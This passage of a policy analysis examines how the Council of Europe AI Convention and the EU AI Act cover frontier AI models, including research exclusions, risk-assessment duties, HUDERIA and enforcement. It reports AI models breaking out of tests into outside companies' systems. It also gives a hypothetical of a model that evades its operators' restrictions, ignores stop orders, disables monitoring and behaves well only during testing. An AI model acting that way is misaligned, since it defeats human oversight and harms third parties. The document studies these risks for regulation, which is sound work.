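Of the treaty's exclusions, the one for research matters most for safety testing. The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions apply even to excluded research. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for experiments, and Article 25 has them exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research or in the private sector.

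The research exclusion also weakens once a system is available. According to the Explanatory Report, a system that comes out of such research must then comply "in principle" with the treaty, including in how its developers designed and built it. Their early choices can therefore be reviewed, but only after the system becomes available. Babická and Giacomin warn that developers may build systems that violate human rights by design, because nobody has to check the systems at the start.

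### A public release of a frontier model

When a company releases a frontier model to the public, the research exclusion no longer covers the model and the private-sector clause applies. A general-purpose model that millions of people can use for persuasion, surveillance or hacking has the potential to interfere with rights. The company's obligations then depend on the country's declaration and the national law behind it. Norway's government would have to apply the treaty's risk-management duties to the company, while Ukraine's could rely on weaker measures.

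Release is also when a government could most easily enforce testing during development. It could bar a model from its market until the developer shows that it ran certain tests. The treaty permits such a rule, and the commentary on design and development supports it, but Article 3 does not require one.

It is less certain which state has to act. Most leading developers are in non-Party countries, and their products reach Europe over the internet. The EU's declaration covers systems placed on the EU market or used there, wherever the company is based. Norway's declaration refers only to the "activities of private actors", which leaves open whether Norway must deal with a model that a Californian company trained at home and offers to users in Oslo. A sensible reading is that Norway must at least address the risks to people in Norway, since Article 3 covers the impacts of private activities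 as well as the activities themselves.

Some companies publish a model's weights and let others build products with them. The Explanatory Report treats model building as part of developing systems, and anyone with suitable software can run the weights, so the argument that weights alone are not yet a "system" is weak.

### An unreleased model used only inside the laboratory

A laboratory may keep its best model internal for months while its staff use it to write software or carry out AI research. The treaty exempts this use only if it counts as "research and development" and the model counts as "not yet made available for use", but it does not define either phrase.

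A company that uses its unreleased model to screen job applicants is not doing research, so the research exclusion should not apply. The private-sector clause would then cover the model like any other recruitment software. But if the model is designing experiments for its own successor, the company has a good case that all of this work is research on systems nobody outside can use.

The opposite argument is that the laboratory has made the model available for use by giving its own employees access. The treaty's wording allows this reading, since it does not say that the public or a customer must have access. But the Explanatory Report groups "supply" with making a system available as one stage of the lifecycle, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of systems passing to someone else. The laboratory's interpretation is therefore probably stronger.

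The treaty's limited coverage of unreleased models is a serious gap for frontier safety. Someone could steal such a model's weights, or the model could act against its developer's wishes on the company's own computers, before the treaty required any government to have rules on either. The exception for dangerous "testing or similar activities" might apply if the model has access to outside networks or personal data, but it is unclear whether everyday internal use is similar to testing.

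Governments would still have to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about risks arising in research. But they can share only what they know, and Article 25 gives them no power to make a laboratory disclose these risks.

### A model under test that enters an outside company's systems

Between July and September 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' systems while being tested by their developers. These break-ins helped prompt the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They are the clearest test case for the treaty's research exclusion because they happened during testing but affected people who had no part in it.

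The exception for hazardous testing should apply here. A break-in can expose personal data or private correspondence, and European human rights law also protects a company's property. Under Article 3, the testing need only have had the potential to interfere with rights, so a government would not have to show that the model read someone's messages.

But the treaty does not specify whether to judge that potential before or after the test. A developer that believed its test environment was sealed off could argue that it had planned a harmless experiment. If that argument were accepted, a developer that made a mistake in setting up its test would fall outside the treaty until something went wrong. The phrase "in such a way" suggests that how the developer actually carried out the test matters more than what it believed.

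At its broadest, the second reading could cover every test of a frontier model's hacking ability, since any barrier might fail. That would leave little of the research exclusion for such models. A workable rule would fall between the two readings and depend on factors such as internet access, the model's known abilities and the quality of the barriers. Babická and Giacomin note that the treaty does not explain how to identify potentially harmful activities. The Parties could recommend criteria once their Conference exists.

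Even if the exception applies, it only brings the test back under the private-sector clause. A state that had chosen other appropriate measures might argue that its ordinary law against computer intrusion was enough. Such a law can punish a break-in, but it may do little to make a developer check its barriers beforehand, and it may be hard to apply if no human intended the intrusion. Norway, by contrast, would have to apply the treaty's risk-management duties to the developer. If a public testing body ran the test or hired the developer to run it, the full treaty would apply unless the government invoked national security.

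The developer and the company it harmed may also be in different countries. If only the harmed company's country is a Party, it must address the impact on its territory but has little power over how the developer runs its next test. If only the developer's country is a Party, it has that power but may face less pressure to use it.

### A military or intelligence contract

The treaty does not apply to a company's work adapting a frontier model to help an army plan operations, because that work is national defence. If an intelligence agency hires the company, the work would normally fall under the clause on public authorities, but the national security exemption lets the government choose not to apply the treaty. The government must still respect human rights law, but it need not report to the other Parties on how it does so. Ævarsdóttir considered the lack of reporting a further weakness,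 because states at least have to report on how they deal with private companies.

The same model often serves both soldiers and the public. The treaty still covers dual-use systems for their civilian purposes, so a company cannot take its public chatbot out of scope by selling a version to a defence ministry. It is less clear whether the treaty covers the original training run, which prepared the model for both uses. The best reading is that it does, to the extent that the company meant to sell the model to civilians.

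A government could also treat the tests as a security matter. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons produce information that governments have good reasons to keep secret. If a security agency runs these tests, the exemption could remove some of the most important frontier tests from the treaty, even for a model that millions of people use.

The EU's ratification will do little to bring its members' security services under the treaty's rules, because the EU has no general power over them. The AI Act also has a national security exclusion, which an EU document published by EU Monitor compares with the treaty's. The treaty's exemption for activities "related to" national security is looser than the Act's exclusion for systems used "exclusively" for that purpose.

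### The loophole argument and the replies to it

The Parliamentary Assembly called the different treatment of private companies "a significant loophole", because they develop and deploy many AI systems. It approved this opinion unanimously, according to its own news service. The Assembly asked every member state to apply the treaty fully to companies when it ratifies. It also argued that this different treatment conflicts with the European Court of Human Rights' case law, under which states must protect people against abuses by private actors.

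Ævarsdóttir, who wrote the report behind the opinion, called the result a system "à la carte". In her account of the negotiations, a draft published in December 2023 still had an option that covered public and private actors equally, alongside weaker alternatives. Later proposals would have covered companies by default and let states opt out, in one version only under strict conditions. The closed drafting group produced the final wording at the very end, with no meaningful discussion in the plenary.

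Other European bodies had similar objections. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which took part as an observer, told the final plenary that treating companies separately, including through non-binding regulation, created "an important protection gap". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently.

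The main defence of the choice is that it allowed more countries to sign. Ævarsdóttir partly accepted this. She wanted full coverage but proposed no amendment on private companies, because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise. But she also quotes a letter in which campaigners told the US Secretary of State that if the United States was worried about its domestic law, it should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

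The campaigners have the better argument about drafting. An opt-out would have given the United States what it needed while making full coverage the default, and a government that wanted less would have had to say so publicly. Under the present text, applying the treaty to companies and taking other measures are equally acceptable. Some governments might have refused to sign a treaty that made them look like exceptions, but this is hard to check because the negotiating record is confidential.

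The loophole is also smaller in Europe than critics suggest. The EU's declaration covers companies active in its 27 member countries, and Norway has made its own declaration, so 28 of the Council of Europe's 46 members have already chosen to apply the detailed duties to companies, subject to the limits in the EU's declaration. The choice matters most for the United Kingdom, Switzerland, and countries outside Europe with large AI industries.

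Defenders can also point out that human rights duties continue to apply whatever a state declares. Stoyanova argues that the treaty itself obliges states to regulate private actors, including through preventive measures against the risk of harm. This is a good answer to the claim that a state could choose other measures and then do nothing. It is less useful for frontier models, because human rights law contains little about testing them.

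Defenders of the security exemption usually give the same reply, that the treaty creates no new rights. The Conference of International NGOs, which represents campaign groups at the Council of Europe, argued that such a treaty had no need to exempt national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023) had pointed out during the talks that existing treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security, but only where the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty already works this way.

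The Assembly proposed similar wording for AI, under which a state could limit the treaty only where necessary for security or defence. It also wanted to delete the separate defence exclusion. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exemptions. In July 2024, ECNL still listed the security exemption among the treaty's main flaws in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024).

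A state can strengthen its declaration at any time without renegotiating the treaty. The drafters expected countries that start with other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies develops, and the Assembly hoped that reporting and peer pressure would encourage this. This option is probably the most useful feature of Article 3 for frontier models, because a government could extend the detailed duties to developers with a single letter to the Council of Europe. But Article 3 does not require changes to strengthen coverage, so a later government could replace full coverage with "other appropriate measures", as long as it kept to its existing human rights obligations.

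## What the treaty requires states to do about risk

A government that extends the treaty's detailed duties to companies, as Norway has done, must have measures on risk management, reliability, transparency and remedies. These duties cover many subjects that matter for frontier safety, but each government decides how much to require of developers.

### The four duties closest to frontier safety

The most important provision is Article 16 of the Council of Europe's treaty, which requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable its effects could be. They must include monitoring and written records, and apply repeatedly during the system's life. They must also require testing, "where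 appropriate", before first use and again after any significant modification. Retesting is useful for frontier models because developers keep changing them after release, and further training can add abilities that the first tests did not cover.

Article 16 also requires each Party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is only to assess, so a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied. The provision refers to "certain uses" of AI, so it fits a ban on face recognition in public squares better than a pause in training a model.

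Article 12 requires Parties to promote the reliability of AI systems, which they could do through quality and security requirements. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds that developers should make systems "secure and safe by design" and lists robustness and cybersecurity among the relevant features.

Article 8 obliges Parties to have transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk. The commentary's examples of oversight include audits and continuous monitoring of developing capabilities. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report misconduct or false public statements by AI companies, which could be valuable because employees often learn of a problem long before regulators do. However, governments must balance transparency against trade secrets and national security, and frontier developers are likely to object to disclosure on those grounds.

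Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations. Parties must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies. People affected must be able to complain and must get enough information to contest a decision. These measures work for someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but they do little to prevent a disaster because they mostly help people after a system has affected them.

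The commentary's clearest reference to losing control of an AI system is in its section on Article 15, which covers procedural safeguards. It says that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. This is close to what frontier safety researchers want, but the passage concerns systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, and the commentary is not binding.

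### How the qualifying words change what a state owes

The treaty's verbs and qualifiers determine how much another Party could complain about.

| Wording | Example | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects (Article 15) | The result itself, within existing law |
| "measures to ensure" | Transparency and oversight requirements (Article 8) | Measures that put such requirements in place |
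| "seek to ensure" | Dealing adequately with adverse impacts (Article 16) | A serious attempt, even if it fails |
| "where appropriate" | Testing before first use (Article 16) | Testing in those cases where it is appropriate, which the state judges first |
| "as appropriate" and "could include" | Reliability (Article 12) | Some effort to promote reliability, with security requirements as an option |

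Suppose a released model helps a criminal attack a power grid. Because the government promised measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response, critics would have to show that it had made no serious attempt in order to prove a breach. The attack itself would be evidence of a breach if the government had promised to ensure that AI systems caused no such harm.

The phrase "where appropriate" still leaves a government with some obligation. States must interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose, and Article 1 ties the strictness of a state's measures to the severity and probability of harm. A government that required tests for recruitment software but none for a model with known hacking abilities would struggle to defend that choice. A weak test would be much easier to defend, because the treaty sets no standard for what a test must involve.

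The commentary describes the purpose of Article 16 as "a uniform approach" to identifying and assessing risks, but it is written on the assumption that each Party is best placed to make its own regulatory choices. Governments may write risk categories into law, leave the assessment to companies, or require assessments only for certain types of system. A group of states could therefore name frontier models as one of those types without changing the treaty, though they would not have to agree on a definition.

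### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method

The Council of Europe has also published a method for carrying out such assessments, called HUDERIA. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. As the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out, it has four parts:

1. Context-based risk analysis. A team describes the system, works through lists of risk factors and maps possible harms across 17 areas, such as physical integrity, privacy and democracy. It then decides whether the system should go ahead and how much further assessment it needs.
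2. Stakeholder engagement. The team works out whom the system could affect, considers what its own members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook, and consults people, especially those in vulnerable situations.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The team examines how each harm could come about and rates it again in more detail.
4. Mitigation plan. The team tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the victims to their earlier position, and compensates them only as a last resort.

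The team should repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change. Users may also reorder the parts or leave some out.

Under HUDERIA, teams rate severity by scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far victims can return to their earlier situation), and they rate probability separately. HUDERIA has no formula for combining the ratings, so teams may use numbers, a risk matrix or written rules.

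The first part also includes "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. They cover, for example, whether existing tools would do the job better, whether the team has the resources to control the risks, and how people might misuse the system.

HUDERIA is voluntary. The Council of Europe says that it is neither an aid to interpreting the treaty nor a means of implementing it, and that its detailed resources are not examples of best practice or minimum standards. A government can ignore HUDERIA without breaking any rule, and completing every step does not in itself show that a company complies with any rule.

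The Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025. That June the Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots that would inform an updated version in early 2026. The 2026 publication contains no pilot results, so there is little evidence of how well the method works in practice.

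The supporting materials are also behind schedule. The Council of Europe planned to develop them in 2025, according to its *HUDERIA* page, but in February 2026 the ministers approved only those for the first part. Guidance on how responsibilities are divided was still to come. Its absence matters for frontier models because the developer, the cloud provider and the company that builds a product on the model each control different safeguards.

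### A frontier model put through Article 16 and HUDERIA

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model in a country that applies the treaty's detailed duties to private companies. Its tests show that the model gives people without scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. They also show that when the model works on long tasks on its own, it sometimes gets around its operators' restrictions and continues after they tell it to stop.

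Under Article 16, the government must have measures to identify and reduce both risks. A biological attack would threaten people's lives, so the link to human rights is clear, and it is hard to see how testing could be inappropriate. The government can require an assessment of misuse even if the company intends the model to be a harmless assistant, because Article 16 requires governments to take account of intended use but does not limit them to it.

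Article 16 does not settle whether the company may release the model. It sets no level of risk at which a government must block a release, and it allows governments to consider a system's benefits too. One government might require the company to remove the dangerous ability, while another might accept a filter that blocks suspicious requests.

HUDERIA would help a conscientious team find the weapon risk. Its risk factors include malicious use and the repurposing of a system, and for repurposing it mentions "dual-use" and "capability escalation". The zero questions focus on the marginal risk that AI adds, which frontier developers also try to measure by comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who have only a search engine.

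Severity is easy to rate. Mass death is the most serious kind of harm, an outbreak could cross borders, and its effects are irreversible. Probability is much harder to rate, because there are few past cases and one determined person might be enough to cause an outbreak.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the team combines the ratings. Suppose it scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An attack with a severity of 5 and a probability of 1 scores 5, the same as a trivial nuisance that is almost certain to occur. If the team instead decides that any irreversible harm to large numbers of people needs a full assessment, the attack goes to the top of the list. HUDERIA permits both approaches. It also allows a team to stop after the first part if the harms it has found are "insignificant or unlikely", so the team could dismiss a small chance of a catastrophe without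 examining it properly.

If the team continues, the mitigation plan's order of preference is useful. Nobody can restore or compensate the dead, so the company has to concentrate on avoiding or reducing the risk. It could withhold the model, train it without certain data or limit who can use it.

HUDERIA handles the second test result less well. It includes built-in limits on what a system can do by itself, and it warns that human supervision can become "illusory" when people rely too much on AI. But these points mainly concern systems that make decisions about people or interact with them, such as a tool that ranks benefit claims. A model that disables a monitoring program in a data centre has not made a decision about anyone. HUDERIA also calls for thorough evaluation, including by independent experts, but does not address the possibility that a model behaves well only during testing.

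Stakeholder engagement does not fit either hazard. It is designed to identify the groups a system could affect and learn from their experience, as when a welfare office consults benefit claimants. A pandemic could affect everyone, and most people know little about virology or AI agents. The team can bring in outside experts, but it would then rely on their technical judgement, for which HUDERIA provides few standards.

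### Whether the right to life already covers catastrophic risk

One reply to these gaps is that states already have a duty to prevent catastrophes. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must take reasonable steps to protect people's lives, including from dangers that private actors create. On this argument, governments must already regulate frontier models, because they have acknowledged that these models could cause serious harm and cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger.

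If the argument is right, it applies to all 46 members of the Council of Europe, whether or not they join the AI Convention. The argument must rest on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), because the Explanatory Report says the AI treaty creates no new human rights obligations. HUDERIA also lists Article 2 of the ECHR among the rights relevant to physical integrity.

The Court's best-known test makes the argument look weak. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who became fixated on a pupil killed the pupil's father. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps, but it found no violation. A government that permits the release of a frontier model usually cannot identify the future attacker or the victims.

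Later cases on dangerous activities are more helpful. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people living nearby, about two years after an expert report warned of the danger. The Court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. The residents did not have to show that the authorities could have predicted which of them would die.

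*Kotilainen v Finland* (2020) is perhaps the closest precedent for weapon risks. Police interviewed a man about videos he had posted online but let him keep his licensed gun, and the next day he killed ten people at his college. The Court accepted that the police had no reason to foresee an immediate attack on identifiable people. It still found a violation, because guns are so dangerous that taking his away would have been a reasonable precaution. A model that helps novices make weapons is also a dangerous tool, but the police were dealing with one man, while a model may have millions of users.

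The Court has also accepted some scientific uncertainty. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025), which concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, it held that Italy had to protect residents even though nobody could prove exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health. But the authorities had known about the pollution for many years, whereas with a frontier AI risk that has never materialised, it is uncertain whether the harm will occur at all.

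These cases suggest that the right-to-life argument is strongest when a government has evidence about a particular model, such as test results showing that it gives novices substantial help with a weapon. Those results would play much the same role as the expert report on the rubbish tip. The argument is weaker for a general fear that some future model might escape human control, even though many researchers consider that the greater danger.

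Even a strong claim under Article 2 would not produce common safety rules. The Court leaves states a wide choice of means and does not demand the impossible, so it might condemn a government for doing nothing without telling it which tests to require. It also usually rules years after people have died. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), the Court found fault with gaps in Switzerland's climate rules before the worst harm had occurred, but it relied on the right to private and family life and on the special features of climate change. It let an association bring the case but rejected the individual applicants because climate change had not affected them severely enough. Individuals who bring claims about AI risk could be rejected for the same reason.

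National borders are another problem. On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others*, the Court refused to let young people in Portugal hold other countries responsible for the effects of their emissions. Someone in Norway who feared a model developed in the United Kingdom would probably have trouble bringing a case against the British government.

### Whether abstract duties have to be weak

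Stoyanova defends the treaty's abstract duties by pointing to its link to human rights law and by comparing it with the EU's AI Act. The Act lists certain uses of AI, such as examining asylum claims, as high-risk. But a listed system can escape that category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and Stoyanova shows how hard it is to decide when such exceptions apply. The AI Convention has no risk categories, so a company cannot avoid its general principles by arguing that its system belongs in a lower one.

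She also expects the treaty and human rights law to influence each other. The Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the 1950 convention, so it could use the treaty's principles, such as reliability and risk management, to develop its case law. For frontier models, this could strengthen a claim under Article 2. If the Court had to decide whether testing a model before release was a reasonable precaution, Article 16 would be evidence that European governments already considered it reasonable.

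The opposing view is that duties this general let governments do too little. Stoyanova's own analysis provides much of the support for this view. She finds that the treaty confuses risks with "adverse impacts", which makes the duties less clear, and that its failure to specify existing human rights obligations raises doubts about whether it fills the gap it was meant to. The 2020 feasibility study had identified four such gaps. The first two were the lack of specific obligations and the lack of principles designed for AI, and the other two concerned harms to society as a whole and harms that cross borders. Stoyanova notes that most of the treaty's provisions address the first two, but a frontier catastrophe would probably involve the last two.

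The Zero Draft of June 2022 went further than the final treaty, with separate rules for significant and unacceptable risks. Some unacceptable risks would have led directly to a ban, and others to a full or partial ban if no other measure could reduce them. The revised draft of early 2023 no longer included these risk levels, even before the hardest bargaining began.

The opposing view is stronger for frontier models, because the relevant cases are about guns, waste and explosions, and a court could take many years to derive a testing standard for AI from them.

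### The duties compared with the five safety measures

The treaty covers testing before release better than any other measure. Article 16 expressly provides for it and for new tests after significant changes. But each government decides when testing is appropriate, and the treaty does not specify which abilities to test or what should follow a bad result. It also allows testing to wait until just before first use, which may be too late for a model already working inside the company that developed it.

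The treaty's articles do not require independent evaluation. According to the Explanatory Report, testing "may include" giving independent auditors access to aspects of a system, and audits are one possible form of oversight under Article 8. A government could use the testing article or Article 8 as a basis for a law on outside evaluators. It could also let developers evaluate their own models, as long as it had some way of overseeing compliance with the treaty.

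Several of the treaty's provisions are useful for incident reporting. Governments must have measures for monitoring and documenting risks, authorised bodies must receive information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and Parties exchange relevant information as appropriate. However, no article requires a developer to report a serious incident within a set time. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported, because the commentary mentions public reporting only for adverse impacts, and only where appropriate.

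Security of model weights has the weakest basis in the treaty. Under Article 12, reliability measures "could include" security requirements, and the commentary mentions cybersecurity. But the article is about whether people can trust a system's outputs. A model can be just as reliable after it is stolen, so a government could promote reliability without doing anything to prevent theft.

The treaty has no thresholds that trigger action when a model gains a certain ability. Its nearest equivalent is the requirement that each government assess, by its own standards, the need for a moratorium or ban. The commentary recommends reviewing such measures and lifting them once the risk has fallen far enough. The experts in the Oxford account wanted measures that take effect automatically, but under Article 16 a government first has to decide that there is a problem.

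## The European Union's frontier-model rules and how they fit under the treaty

EU law already has much of what the AI Convention lacks for frontier models. The AI Act puts the most capable models in their own legal category, requires their developers to report serious incidents and protect the model weights, and lets a regulator fine developers that don't comply. It applies in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. A frontier treaty for the whole region would therefore have to fit around the AI Act, even though the other 19 states had no vote on it.

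### Which models count as having systemic risk

The Act places light duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, on every general-purpose model, and heavier duties on any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is close to the ordinary meaning of a frontier model, and the standard rises as the technology improves.

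Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 adds a presumption. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Engineers estimate the figure by allowing about six operations for each of the model's weights, for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

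6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

That puts it at more than three times the threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or the number of businesses using it. Designation may prove the more important route, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

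### What developers of these models must do

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The article is short, and words like "adequate" leave about as much open as the wording of the AI Convention does. But the EU later produced a document that fills in the detail.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, while others must convince the Commission in some other way.

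| Safety measure | Article 55 | What the Safety and Security chapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluation, including adversarial tests that try to make the model misbehave | Assessment of four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation. A report to the regulator, normally by the time of release |
| Independent evaluation | No express duty | Outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company cannot find qualified people |
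| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. 5 days for a serious security breach, such as stolen weights |
| Security of model weights | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | A security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state |
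| Thresholds that trigger action | None | The company defines its own risk levels and may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |

The four named risks include both hazards from the earlier example, in which a model helps novices work towards a biological weapon and sometimes ignores an order to stop. A signatory of the Code has to analyse such risks, whereas a team using HUDERIA may set them aside as unlikely.

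The Code's incident deadlines also fill a gap in the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The theft of a model's weights does not clearly meet that definition until someone uses them to cause harm, but the Code makes the theft itself reportable.

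The chapter is weakest on thresholds. Each company decides how much risk is too much, so two developers could get the same test result and, in good faith, reach opposite decisions. The security goal also falls short of what the experts in the Oxford account want, because a company can meet it without being able to keep out hackers working for a state.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Article 55 also binds companies that did not sign if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

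### Models that are not yet on the market

Like the AI Convention, the EU's rules have a gap for models that developers have not released. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's preamble adds that a model used only inside a company does not count as on the market, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research can therefore stay outside the Act, at least while it has no plans to sell the model.

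The rules are less clear for a model that the company does intend to release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This seems to conflict with Article 2(8). But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The most plausible reading is that once a company releases a model, it must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. It is doubtful that the Commission could demand access before release if the company objected, and a court may have to decide.

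The treaty's wording is broader than the Act's for tests that go wrong. Article 3 of the AI Convention brings testing back into scope if it could interfere with human rights. The Act brings back only "testing in real world conditions", meaning planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. This does not cover a model that breaks out of a sealed test and into another company's computers, so the treaty and the Act differ in scope on this point. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) nevertheless argues that their scopes match and that the EU should implement the treaty only through the Act and other EU law. For such a breakout, the EU would have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

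### The AI Office's powers and its first months

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Companies have had to comply since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers by article:

- Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information.
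- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and require access to it.
- Article 93 covers corrective measures, which can go as far as taking a model off the EU market.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Stan notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

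The Office began with the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the Office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models.

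The Office is small for this job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. They have to judge tests by companies that employ thousands of people and release new models every few months. The Office can hire outside experts, but few people have the skills, and developers want to hire them too.

The Office's first embarrassment came in July 2026, before its powers began, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post", as 高 reports, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. The criticism is fair, but Article 2(8) may mean that developers have no duty to report anything if the models in a test are not yet on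 the EU market.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", a law meant to simplify its AI rules. The omnibus delays the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, bans some further uses of AI and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The update highlights no changes to the duties on frontier models.

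The new enforcement role affects most frontier developers because they sell products built on their own models. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI, for example, deals with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, including courts, policing, border control and certain financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

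Concentrating this power in Brussels is probably sensible. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for supervising AI products. If frontier rules had depended on 27 national regulators, many would not have been ready.

### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

On 16 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe should help to "pace the frontier". She warned about AI-enabled hacking and models that improve themselves, and pointed to heads of AI companies who wanted to slow down. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the response (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*) and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

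The plan behind the speech was modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts". Under that plan, the companies would decide how fast to move, with help from the EU. Von der Leyen did not propose changing Article 55 or setting a capability level at which development must stop.

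Her critics raised different objections. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that she had copied the language of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while working with industry to loosen the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness about the risks, but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what happens if nobody can show that a system remains under human control.

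Uuk's list is the most useful for judging the law. The Code provides for outside evaluators, but it allows generous exceptions and lets the company choose the evaluators. Uuk is right about red lines, since companies set their own. The AI Office could still order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but the EU has not announced when it would do so.

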